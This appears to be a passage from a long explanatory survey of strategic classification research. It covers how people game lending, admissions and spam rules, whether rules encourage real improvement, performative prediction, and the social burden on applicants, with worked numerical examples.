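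Separable costs also make any change free if the new features cost less in total than the old ones. A family with 400 books and no certificate, for example, can swap 250 of the books for a certificate at no cost. Few real features can be traded like this. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) calls separability "somewhat restrictive" and notes that more recent work usually measures cost by the distance between the old features and the new ones. Under a distance, every change costs something, including giving books away.

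### Costs that make the problem hard

Hardt and colleagues extended their method to applicants who can game a rule in several ways, each requiring a different amount of effort for the same change, and who use whichever is easiest. Jury then needs a threshold for each way and accepts only people who meet all of them. The number of possible threshold combinations grows quickly. With 1,000 examples, there are about a million combinations for two ways of gaming and about a million billion for five.

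Any cost function on a finite population can be broken down into price lists, but it may take a huge number of them. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, finding a rule very close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems with no known fast method, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

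The proof uses only two costs, 1.5 and 2.5. Since acceptance is worth 2, applicants will always make a move that costs 1.5 and never one that costs 2.5. Accepting one set of features therefore lets in everyone who can reach it for 1.5, whether they deserve it or not. Jury has to accept features that many deserving applicants and few undeserving ones can reach.

Hardt and colleagues showed that this choice can be as hard as a logic puzzle called 3SAT. Each clause in the puzzle has three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false". To solve it, you set each letter to either true or false so that at least one condition in every clause holds.

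To turn the puzzle into an admissions problem, they created a group of deserving applicants for every pair of clauses. Jury can let such a group in by picking one condition from each of the two clauses, as long as the two don't contradict each other. But every condition it picks also lets in a group of undeserving applicants. (Accepting the deserving group's own features is no way out, because an enormous undeserving group can copy those.)

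With ten clauses there are 45 deserving groups. If each adds 2 to Jury's score, admitting them all adds 90. Each undeserving group admitted subtracts 8.9. If Jury uses one condition per clause, it admits ten undeserving groups, which subtract 89, and it finishes with 1. If it uses one more condition, the undeserving groups subtract 97.9 and it finishes with −7.9, which is worse than the 0 it would get by rejecting everybody. Jury can therefore do better than rejecting everybody only if the puzzle has a solution.

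The result holds even if Jury knows the correct decision for every applicant, so the difficulty lies in choosing a rule. But it applies only to the worst case and to getting extremely close to the best accuracy, within a margin that shrinks as the population grows. It doesn't rule out a fast method that gets within, say, one percentage point of the best.

### Review spam on Apontador

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on Apontador, a Brazilian site where people post short reviews, called tips, of places. They used 7,076 tips, half of them spam, and described each by 15 features, including the number of web links, the number of words and how many followers the author had.

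Most of these features are technically easy for a spammer to change, so the costs mainly reflect lost revenue, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model. Removing links or phone numbers, posting on the page of a place that few people visit, or gaining followers costs 1 per standard deviation of change. Adding words or capital letters costs only 0.1. Hardt and colleagues call these values "rather arbitrary".

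Hardt and colleagues compared their classifier with a linear support vector machine, a standard method that adds up weighted features and places the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. The support vector machine gives a feature more weight if it helps to separate spam from honest tips in past data. Hardt and colleagues' classifier bases its weights on how hard each feature is to change, and uses the past data only to place the threshold.

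The comparison would have been unfair to the standard support vector machine if Hardt and colleagues' classifier had known exactly how much effort each change took spammers. They therefore added random errors to the classifier's assumptions about that effort, and made changes harder for spammers by an amount, based on squared distance, that the classifier didn't know about. They also varied how far spammers were willing to go. Their classifier was more accurate than the support vector machine even when its assumptions were well off and there was only a little gaming.

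A mixture of the two did better still over a range of settings. Hardt and colleagues treated the support vector machine's score as one more feature that is hard to fake, and blended its weights with the prices. At one end of the range, the mixture keeps the ordinary classifier's weights and moves its threshold, as the lender does when it goes from 50 to 70. A company could make that change without replacing its existing system.

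Hardt and colleagues used real tips but simulated the gaming, calculating each best response from a formula. The experiment shows that the method tolerates errors in its assumptions about how hard each feature is to change, but it can't show whether real spammers would respond this way.

### How many examples does the institution need?

A lender has to learn its rule from a limited number of past applicants. Without gaming, the number it needs depends on the VC dimension of the rules it is choosing between. This is the largest number of applicants that those rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Cut-offs on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can accept the lower of two scores and reject the higher. If one of the rules is perfect and the VC dimension is $d$, the number of examples needed to get the error below $\varepsilon$, with a probability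 of failure of at most $\delta$, is proportional to

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough to guarantee a good rule.

Gaming turns each rule $h$ into a more generous one, which accepts everybody who can reach accepted features. If $N_x$ is the set of features that an applicant at $x$ can afford to move to, the new rule is

$$h^{N}(x) = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad h(x') = 1 \text{ for some } x' \in N_x$$

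The strategic VC dimension is the VC dimension of these more generous rules. For the lender's cut-offs it is still 1, because a cut-off of 70 becomes a cut-off of 50. Researchers had found similarly reassuring results for linear rules with distance costs, and for any rules with separable costs. It seemed likely that easily learned rules would stay easy to learn when people could make only small, simple changes.

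*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) proved that this is false. A small version of its construction uses the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and has one rule for each of their eight subsets. The rule for 1 and 3 accepts only the values 1.101 and 3.101, and the rule for 1 and 2 accepts only 1.11 and 2.11. The decimals record which numbers belong to the rule, so no value appears in two different rules. A single accepted applicant is therefore enough to identify the rule, and the VC dimension is 1.

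If everyone can now move by up to a third, an applicant at 1⅓ can reach anything from 1 to 1⅔, and so gets in under every rule that includes the number 1, whatever decimals follow it. The same is true of applicants at 2⅓ and 3⅓ for the numbers 2 and 3. The eight rules can now divide these three applicants in all eight possible ways, which raises the VC dimension to 3. The lender can no longer infer anything about the second or third applicant from learning that the first got in.

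A longer list of numbers raises the strategic VC dimension further. Filmus and colleagues constructed a single class of rules with a VC dimension of 1 whose strategic VC dimension is infinite, however short the distance people can move. The separable case avoids this problem because gaming reduces every rule to a threshold on how much effort a position takes to reach. Here, moving up and moving down both take effort, so gaming doesn't reduce the complicated rules to simple ones.

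Filmus and colleagues also found a condition under which rules remain learnable after gaming. A fixed formula with a fixed number of adjustable parameters must be able to describe all the rules, and another formula must be able to describe who can move where. The formulas may use addition, multiplication, exponentials, logarithms and comparisons, as well as phrases such as "there is a value for which". Linear rules, decision trees and the usual kinds of neural networks all qualify, as do the common measures of distance.

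The proof works because the more generous rule is itself a formula of this type, since it only adds "there is a point within reach that the original rule accepts". The most general form of the result guarantees that some finite number of examples is enough, without giving the number. Filmus and colleagues calculated explicit limits for a narrower set of formulas that still covers most of the standard examples. The result is mostly good news for real lenders, because banks don't encode information in the decimals of their cut-offs.

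### Learning from applicants who have already adapted

In all of these results, the institution can learn from honest features. But an institution whose rule is already in use sees only what applicants submit after adapting to that rule. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a lender in this position that handles applicants one at a time and can change its rule after each. Gaming harms the lender only when the applicant doesn't deserve a loan, since approving a deserving applicant is correct even if they gamed the rule.

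One method for learning applicants' real features is for the lender to accept everybody from time to time. Applicants who know they will be accepted have no reason to change anything, so the lender sees their real features and can discard every candidate rule that would have misjudged them. The rest of the time, the lender picks at random from the remaining rules and announces its choice before the applicant responds. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, the method accepts everyone in about 2.6% of rounds, or roughly 260 times.

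The lender also has to know which changes each applicant could make. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier proof that without this knowledge, the lender's mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules. They also assume that the lender eventually learns whether each applicant deserved the loan, even though a real lender has no repayment records for applicants it turned down. Over a long enough period, choosing rules at random doesn't help much, because under any method the number of mistakes must grow with the number of changes open to each applicant.

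### When everybody buys books

In the original game, an applicant's cost of gaming the rule doesn't depend on what other applicants do. Hossain and colleagues point out that if all parents bought the books in the earlier example, books would stop being cheap. Gaming can also become riskier as more people do it. One student who falsely claims to be top of the class may go unnoticed, but if many students from one school do it, the university will probably check.

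In the lending example, suppose a point costs 0.1 at first, and the cost rises by 0.01 for every 1% of applicants who buy points. If 10% of applicants buy them, a point costs 0.2 and nobody will add more than 10. The applicants who started within 10 points below the cut-off are then exactly the 10% who buy, so nobody has a reason to change their decision. The lender should publish a cut-off of 60. A cut-off of 70, which was right when people acted independently, would now be too strict and lower accuracy to 74%.

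A situation like this, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, is a Nash equilibrium. There may be several, and the institution wouldn't know which to prepare for. Hossain and colleagues proved that there is only one, and that a computer can find it efficiently, if costs grow with the square of the distance moved, any two applicants affect each other equally, and the harm from other people's gaming grows smoothly and at an increasing rate. The institution can then learn a good rule from examples, but it must know how applicants affect one another as well as what their own changes cost.

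### Do people find their best response?

Every result so far depends on applicants finding and making the best move. To see how well people do this, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave an online task to 100 people in the United States in September 2024. Participants advised a family member who was applying to college and had ten hours to prepare. An AI system would predict the outcome from a weighted sum of scores for the résumé and cover letter, and in some versions also for an interview and a LinkedIn profile. All participants saw the true weights in a bar chart. Each of the first four hours spent on an item added 5 points to its score, each of the next four added 2.5, and each further hour added 1.

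| Weights | Items | Found the best plan | Put all ten hours into one item | Chose another plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Similar | 4 | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Different | 2 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Different | 4 | 1 | 1 | 22 |

When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 people found a best plan. When the weights differed, only 6 of 48 did, even though they had complete and accurate information about the rule. Most of them gave too little time to the most important item. With two items, the best plan was eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, but on average people spent about two hours too few on the résumé. With four items, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, which wasn't worth any time.

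Ebrahimi and colleagues explain this with a formula from research on how people misjudge probabilities, in which a weight $z$ feels like

$$p(z) = \exp\left(-(-\ln z)^{\gamma}\right)$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 means no distortion, and the estimated $\gamma$ for most people in the two-item version was 0.64 or less. Someone with a $\gamma$ of 0.64 would perceive true weights of 0.75 and 0.25 as 0.64 and 0.36. After four hours on the résumé, another hour on it would seem to add 2.5 × 0.64 = 1.6 points, while an hour on the cover letter would seem to add 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. This person would spend six hours on the résumé and four on the cover letter, which is close to what people did on average.

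With those weights, though, the mistake would matter very little, because the best plan adds 25 points to the total score and the six-and-four plan adds 23.75. Counting how many people missed the best plan therefore makes them look worse at gaming than they were. The task also left out the central decision in Hardt and colleagues' game, whether to make a change at all, because everybody had ten hours to spend and no reason to save any.

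Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an institution can be worse off when people are bad at gaming its rule. Applicants who misjudge the rule's weights may stop short of the threshold, do more than necessary or not try at all. If most of those who fall short are deserving, the institution would have done better with applicants who gamed the rule perfectly. In one of the paper's numerical examples, this was true even after the institution had allowed for applicants' misjudgments.

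In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) build a classifier that accounts for such behaviour. They replace the best response with one based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. Their simulated applicants feel losses more strongly than gains, judge their own chances only roughly, and overrate small probabilities. At the paper's usual settings, a 5% chance feels like 11% and an 80% chance like 68%.

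The first of these biases alone is enough to make the lender's adjustment for gaming worse than no adjustment. If applicants feel the cost of each point 2.25 times as strongly, the multiplier Lv and colleagues use, and nothing else changes, they will add only about 9 points instead of 20. The lender's cut-off of 70 then turns away many people it should accept, and its accuracy is 73.8%, compared with 74.2% if it had ignored gaming and kept the cut-off at 50. Lv and colleagues call this failure over-defence. The opposite, under-defence, occurs when applicants make bigger changes than the institution prepared for.

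In simulations on credit card data, a classifier trained on the assumption that applicants are rational was 76.1% accurate when they were rational and 69.5% accurate when they were biased. Lv and colleagues' classifier was 77.0% accurate with rational applicants and 82.4% accurate with biased ones. On census data with rational applicants, however, it was 75.3% accurate, against 78.5% for the classifier that assumed rationality. A large improvement with biased applicants was to be expected, because their simulated behavior followed the same theory that Lv and colleagues' classifier was built on.

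The more interesting test used two datasets that record how real people changed their features. Lv and colleagues attribute both to Ebrahimi's team.

| Dataset | Model of applicants | Accuracy | Average distance from people's real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job hiring | Rational | 68.4% | 0.297 |
| Job hiring | Prospect theory | 79.8% | 0.148 |
| Medical treatment | Rational | 71.9% | 0.267 |
| Medical treatment | Prospect theory | 78.3% | 0.181 |

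The distances are the better evidence, because they compare what each model predicted with what people did. The prospect theory model roughly halved the error for hiring and cut it by about a third for medical treatment. But Lv and colleagues fitted the model's four adjustable parameters for people's biases to the same two datasets, and they don't mention holding out any participants to test the fit.

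The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. In the college task that Ebrahimi and colleagues described in 2024, everyone with the same set of items started from the same scores, and nobody was truly qualified or unqualified. Lv and colleagues don't explain where the correct decisions in their two datasets came from. Their model also assumes that people misjudge their chances of acceptance, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues assumed that people misjudge the weights. A closer fit to the data therefore supports the idea that people depart predictably from the best response, but it doesn't show which mistake they are making. A lender would need to know, because clearer information about the weights might correct one mistake but not the other.

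## When is adapting to the rule gaming, and when is it real improvement?

A student can raise a test score by learning the subject or by learning tricks that work only on that test, but only learning the subject makes the student more competent. Hardt and colleagues' game does not distinguish between the two. A school that guards against everything students do to raise their scores will also discourage them from learning the subject.

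### Causes and signs of competence

Adapting to a rule is real improvement if it changes a cause of the quality the rule is meant to measure, and gaming if it changes only a sign of that quality. For example, studying raises a test score by raising competence, while test coaching raises the score without changing competence.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned this distinction into a formula. They compare the average true quality $Y$ before people respond to a rule $f$ with the average afterwards:

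$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \text{ after responding to } f\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y\right]$$

The rule encourages improvement if the average change is positive, and gaming otherwise. Because the test uses an average, a rule can pass even when most people game it. If one student in ten studies and gains 10 points of competence, while the other nine buy coaching that adds none, the average gain is still 1 point.

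It is often hard to tell whether a feature causes the quality a classifier is trying to predict or results from it. Miller and colleagues take the example of a software company that counts job applicants' contributions to open-source projects, which anyone can help to write. If contributing teaches people to program, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired become better engineers. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't improve applicants' skills. Skill and contributions go together in the company's past records in both cases, so a classifier trained on those records could give contributions the same weight. Miller and colleagues also cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive, which shows that intuition isn't always a reliable guide.

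A rule that relies only on a proxy can still encourage improvement, depending on how much effort the different changes take. Suppose a school looks only at test scores. If coaching is easier for students who know the material, students will study as well as get coached, and their competence will rise. If coaching and studying take up the same evenings, students will study less than before, and their competence will fall.

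### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues proved that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can also work out the direction of causation. Suppose the software company has a program that takes its data and the manipulation costs, then either returns a rule that raises the average quality or reports that no such rule exists.

The company can use this program to find out whether contributing causes skill or the reverse. The company names skill as the quality to improve, then sets the cost of changing contributions to zero and the cost of every other change prohibitively high. The program returns a rule if contributing causes skill, because some change in contributions will then raise average skill. It reports failure if skill causes contributing, because no change in contributions can then affect skill. Repeating this for every pair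 of linked variables shows which one causes the other.

Records of what people did in the past can't generally establish these causal directions, however many records there are. To do what the company wants, a program would also need causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment that changes one thing and measures the effect on another. Several earlier models assume that the manipulation cost of a change is higher the more the change raises true quality. Miller and colleagues proved that constructing such costs also requires knowing the causal directions.

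The proof assumes that wherever an arrow links a cause to an effect, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This assumption can fail, for instance if a training course helps half of the people who take it and harms the other half equally. Miller and colleagues also stress that they haven't shown the problem to be computationally hard. A company can run experiments, but it is unlikely to succeed if it ignores causes altogether.

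### Getting students to study

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, assume that a teacher already knows what each kind of effort does, and ask whether some grading rule will get students to choose the right kind. A student has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several activities. The teacher can't see the effort, only the features it produces:

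$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\, x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the effort spent on activity $j$, $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much each unit of that effort contributes to feature $i$, and $f_i$ is an increasing function that may flatten as effort grows.

In their classroom example, the features are an exam score and a homework score. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the exam score, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework score. Studying raises either score more slowly, but the teacher can still make it the best choice. The table shows what an hour of each activity adds to the final grade.

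| Exam weight | Homework weight | Studying | Cheating on the exam | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Studying wins whenever the exam's weight is between one third and two thirds, because it raises both scores at once.

If cheating and copying instead added 5 points an hour, no weights would work. A student could replace an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying, get the same two scores, and have 0.2 hours left to raise them further. In general, the teacher can get students to spend all their effort on studying only if

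$$\frac{\text{study's effect on exam}}{\text{cheating's effect on exam}} + \frac{\text{study's effect on homework}}{\text{copying's effect on homework}} \ge 1$$

The sum is 4/3 in the table's example and 0.8 when the shortcuts add 5 points.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a more complicated grading scheme wouldn't help. If any rule under which higher scores never lower the grade can get students to choose a particular mix of activities, a simple weighted sum can too, and a computer can find the weights efficiently. They suggest that a restaurant review site could use the same principle by balancing ratings and visitor numbers. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to visit, but serving better food improves both measures.

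The result depends on the teacher knowing how much each activity contributes to each score. Miller and colleagues showed that this kind of causal knowledge is necessary. The result also assumes that students find their best plan, but most people in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment failed to do so when the weights differed.

A rule based only on things people can't change would prevent gaming, but it would also give students no reason to study. Other rules give people a reason to do things that leave them worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks on a child welfare system that counts a family's use of public services when it estimates risk. Families may then avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of a high score.

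### When applicants really improve

Real improvement can make an institution's rule more accurate than it could otherwise be. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring test on which everyone above some unknown score will do the job well. Suppose that score is 50, and an employer with a limited number of examples sets the cut-off at 53. Applicants can improve their scores by up to 5 points.

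| What applicants do | Who passes, by original score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53 and above | Rejects qualified people from 50 to 53 |
| Inflate their scores | 48 and above | Accepts unqualified people from 48 to 50 |
| Become more skilled | 48 and above | None |

When the points reflect skill, everyone who reaches 53 is qualified by then. Any cut-off from 50 to 55 gives perfect decisions, so the employer only has to choose one in that range. Without improvement, a rule learned from a finite number of examples almost never has zero error. Attias and colleagues conclude that institutions should be cautious about whom they accept, because people they wrongly reject may be able to improve and pass. Their measure of error ignores the extra work this caution requires of people who were already qualified.

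Improvement can also make a rule impossible to learn. In Attias and colleagues' counterexample, rescaled here, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. People who score from 25 to 75 are qualified, except those at one exact score, which the employer doesn't know. People in this range can't change their scores, and everyone else can move to any score. The candidate rules accept up to two separate ranges of scores, so one of them classifies everyone correctly.

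No finite sample is likely to include the one bad value, so the employer can't learn where it is. A rule that accepts at most a quarter of the scale rejects at least half of the people in the middle range. A rule that accepts more has at least an even chance of including the bad value. If it does, everyone outside the middle range could move to that value, and half of all applicants would get in without being qualified. Either way, the expected error is at least 25%.

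The same rules are learnable if the changes are only gaming. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) introduced the strategic VC dimension. If it is finite, a finite number of examples is enough to learn under gaming. For these rules it is 4, because any rule that accepts somebody lets in everyone outside the middle range, and two ranges can divide at most four people in the middle in every possible way. The employer can therefore get close to the best rule, although that rule is wrong about half of the applicants. With real improvement a perfect rule exists, but the employer can't find it, even though the strategic VC dimension is finite.

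The difference arises because the correct decision about a gamer depends only on where they started, while the correct decision about an improver depends on where they end up. But the counterexample also relies on Attias and colleagues' pessimistic assumption that people who can choose among several accepted scores will pick an unqualified one if there is one. Real applicants would have no particular reason to gather at a single bad score.

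Attias and colleagues also showed that the problem disappears if the overlap of any two candidate rules is itself a candidate rule. This is true of single ranges of scores, since two ranges overlap in another range, but not of pairs of ranges. An employer choosing among single ranges can limit itself to the scores between the lowest and highest qualified examples it has seen. Anyone who improves to an accepted score is then truly qualified. This caution doesn't protect against gaming, because if everybody can imitate one accepted applicant, every undeserving person gets in. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) uses this argument to show that no method can guarantee a small error for every possible pattern of gaming, unless each candidate rule accepts everybody or nobody.

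### Applicants who improve and game

Most real changes fall somewhere between pure gaming and certain improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) models this by drawing a new outcome for each applicant after they change their features. Someone who raises their features gets the same chance of success as people who had those features all along, and may still fail.

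In the earlier lending example, an applicant with a score of 50 repays half the time, and anyone will add up to 20 points to reach the cut-off. Suppose adding points now raises an applicant's chance of repaying to match the new score. An applicant who goes from 50 to 70 would repay 70% of the time. With a cut-off of 70, the lender would judge 77% of applicants correctly, compared with 75% when the added points were fake. With a cut-off of 50, it would judge 73% correctly.

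The cut-off of 70 that the lender chose to counter gaming is also the best one here. More generally, Shrivastava and colleagues proved that the best cut-off for a single score lies between the best one for people who don't respond and the best one for people who only game. For rules that add up several weighted features, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

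This model avoids sorting features into causes and signs by assuming that the link between features and outcomes stays the same when people change their features. In effect, it treats every feature as a cause. For example, it would predict that buying books for the home raises a child's chance of doing well at school as much as growing up with them does. Shrivastava and colleagues say their assumption suits skills and substantial credentials better than mere signals, so an institution still needs to know which features affect the outcome before it can decide whether to use the model. In 2023, *Causal Strategic Classification*, which also allowed changes in features to affect outcomes, described work on the subject as far from usable in real social settings.

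*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, a doctoral thesis (Naggita, 2026), includes a model in which each action is clearly either gaming or real improvement. Applicants take the easiest action that meets any one of the lender's criteria. Suppose one applicant could either save money or, with less effort, overstate their income. If the lender accepts people with enough savings or enough income, this applicant will lie about income. If the lender drops the income criterion, the applicant will save. But another applicant may be unable to save but able to get a better-paid job, so dropping that criterion loses a good borrower. Choosing the criteria that bring in the most good borrowers and no bad ones is NP-hard.

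Naggita also simulated people who could both improve and game, using three public datasets and an artificial one. More cautious rules made fewer errors, but too much caution reduced the number of qualified people accepted minus the number of unqualified people accepted. A rule with no errors could still fall short of the best score, because rejecting someone who stays unqualified isn't an error, even if a different rule would have led them to qualify.

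### Rules that change their own training data

A lender can learn whether its applicants' changes are real by publishing a rule and watching who repays. In the lending example, with a cut-off of 50, everyone who started between 30 and 50 ends up at exactly 50. This group will repay 40% of the time if its members gamed the rule, and 50% if the added points are real. The lender will then use these new records to train its next rule, and applicants will respond to that one.

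*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this loop in general. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts, which can happen without anyone gaming the system. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear when an institution uses the rule $\theta$. The performative risk is the rule's average loss $\ell$ on the data it brings about:

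$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

An optimal rule has the lowest performative risk of all. In Hardt and colleagues' game, this is the rule that Jury should publish. A stable rule $\theta_{PS}$ only has to be the best for the data that its own use has produced:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

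An institution that retrains a stable rule on fresh data gets the same rule back.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which could represent two equally large groups of borrowers. A bank predicts that the stronger group will repay with probability $0.5 + \theta$ and the weaker one with probability $0.5 - \theta$. A higher prediction leads to a cheaper loan, which makes repayment more likely, so the true probabilities are $0.7 + 0.2\theta$ and $0.3 - 0.2\theta$. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where repayment counts as 1 and default as 0.

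If the bank starts with $\theta$ at 0.2, retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and $\theta$ soon settles at 0.25. The bank then predicts 75% and 25% for the two groups, and both predictions match the actual rates. But the $\theta$ that minimizes average loss is 0.33, which predicts 83% and 17% when the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Exaggerating the difference drives the groups further apart, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict and lowers the average loss from 0.188 to 0.183. It also harms the weaker group, whose members default more often than they do when $\theta$ is 0.25.

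### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining always settles on a single stable rule if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit. The number $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, so a large value means a clear minimum. The number $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the rule or the data change by one unit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to at most about a thousandth of its starting value.

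Without this condition, retraining may go back and forth forever. Suppose a navigation app predicts whether a road will be jammed. If it predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear. If it predicts a clear road, so many drivers take it that it jams. An app retrained on the latest traffic will alternate between the two predictions and always be wrong.

The condition also rules out sudden jumps in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such jumps as common when an institution uses a cut-off to turn predictions into decisions. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues found in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that retraining on data from several earlier rules, not just the latest, reaches a stable rule in a broader class of problems and can do so faster.

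If the loss also changes with the data at a rate of at most $L$, the distance between a stable rule and an optimal one is at most

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

The two are therefore close when people respond only weakly to the rule. The formula gives a much weaker guarantee when people respond strongly, as they do if gaming takes little effort.

The lending example with pure gaming shows how retraining can stop too soon. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the number of wrong decisions isn't a smoothly curved loss. With the cut-off at 50, applicants who show exactly 50 repay only 40% of the time. When the lender retrains, the cut-off therefore rises to slightly above 50, which would be correct for 75% of the applicants in the data. Once the lender publishes the new cut-off, applicants add slightly more points, and accuracy drops back to about 71%.

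The cut-off rises gradually in this way until it reaches 60. The applicants who show exactly 60 started between 40 and 60 and repay half the time, so rejecting them would not improve accuracy. If the lender changes its rule only when another would be more accurate on its current data, it stays at 60, with an accuracy of 74%. A cut-off of 70 would be 75% accurate once applicants had responded to it, but it appears to be only 71% accurate on the current data because the applicants in that data were aiming for 60.

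*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that an institution can check whether a rule is stable using only the data from that rule. To check whether the rule is optimal, the institution has to know how well each alternative would perform on the data that alternative would produce. The lender could learn this by trying other cut-offs on real applicants, or by simulating their responses if it understood them well enough.

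## Who pays when a rule is hardened against gaming?

Training an image classifier to resist small changes makes it less accurate on unaltered pictures, which hurts its owner. When a lender raises its cut-off score from 50 to 70 to allow for gaming, its decisions become more accurate, but applicants are worse off. Someone with a score of 60 used to get a loan without doing anything, and now has to add 10 points first. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, argued that earlier research had looked only at the institution's side, and proposed a way to measure the burden on the people being classified.

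### The burden on deserving applicants

For each deserving person, Milli and colleagues find the cheapest set of features that the rule accepts. The social burden is the average cost of reaching it:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x':\, f(x')=1} c(x, x') \;\middle|\; y = 1\right]$$

The condition $y=1$ limits the average to deserving people. Those the rule already accepts count as zero. Everyone else counts at the full cost of getting accepted, including people who would give up because acceptance isn't worth that much to them. Milli and colleagues preferred this measure because they doubted that people find their best response, and the measure doesn't assume that they do.

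In the lending example, where the chance of repaying is the score divided by 100, high scores are more common among people who would repay, with a density of $s/5000$ at score $s$. Each point costs 0.1, so the burden of a cut-off $\tau$ is

$$\int_0^{\tau} 0.1\,(\tau - s)\,\frac{s}{5000}\; ds = \frac{\tau^3}{300{,}000}$$

When acceptance is worth 2, the average cost of qualifying is 0.42 for a cut-off of 50 and 1.14 for a cut-off of 70. Milli and colleagues set the value of acceptance at 1, which would halve these figures to 0.21 and 0.57. On either scale, the average cost rises from about a fifth of the value of getting the loan to more than half.

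| Published cut-off | Accuracy after gaming | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 66% | 0.21 |
| 50 | 71% | 0.42 |
| 60 | 74% | 0.72 |
| 70 | 75% | 1.14 |
| 80 | 74% | 1.71 |

Much of this burden is money that nobody spends, because the people furthest below the cut-off don't try to reach it and so lose the loan. Of the applicants who would repay, 91% get a loan when the cut-off is 50 and 75% when it is 70. Their average spending on points rises from 0.15 to 0.23. Together, the lost loans and extra spending leave the average creditworthy applicant worse off by 0.40. Milli and colleagues also considered this combined measure and found that it conflicts with accuracy in the same way.

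### Why accuracy and burden rise together

The theorem applies when the cost of changing a person's features depends on the likelihood of a good outcome, $\ell(x) = P(y=1 \mid x)$. A change that raises this likelihood always has a cost, which grows with the size of the increase, and any other change is free.

With such costs, every rule works like a single threshold on the likelihood, for the same reason that separable costs reduce every rule to a threshold on price.

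If nobody gamed the rule, the most accurate cut-off would be a likelihood of 0.5. Once people do, that cut-off lets in some whose real likelihood is below 0.5. A lower one would let in even more of them, so the institution can gain accuracy only by raising it. But a higher cut-off is also further away for every deserving person below it. Writing $\mathcal{U}(\tau)$ for the accuracy after people respond, we get

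$$\mathcal{U}(\tau) > \mathcal{U}(0.5) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{B}_+(\tau) > \mathcal{B}_+(0.5)$$

As the cut-off rises, accuracy increases to a peak and then declines, while the burden on deserving people never decreases. In the lending example, the peak is at 70. A cut-off of 80 is no more accurate than one of 60 and more than doubles the burden, so the lender has no reason to go past the peak. A cut-off below 50 reduces the burden but makes the lender less accurate than if it had ignored gaming. Milli and colleagues therefore treat the range from the naive cut-off to the peak as the institution's real choice, though a lender that cared a great deal about the burden could go lower.

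Within that range, the last gain in accuracy adds the most burden per point. Going from 50 to 60 regains three points of accuracy and adds 0.30 to the burden, while going from 60 to 70 regains one point and adds 0.42. A lender that gives even modest weight to the burden on applicants would stop before 70. The lender that kept retraining on its latest data stopped at 60 by accident. Milli and colleagues show that such stopping points, which are Nash equilibria, fill an interval that ends at the institution's optimum. Here the interval runs from 60 to 70.

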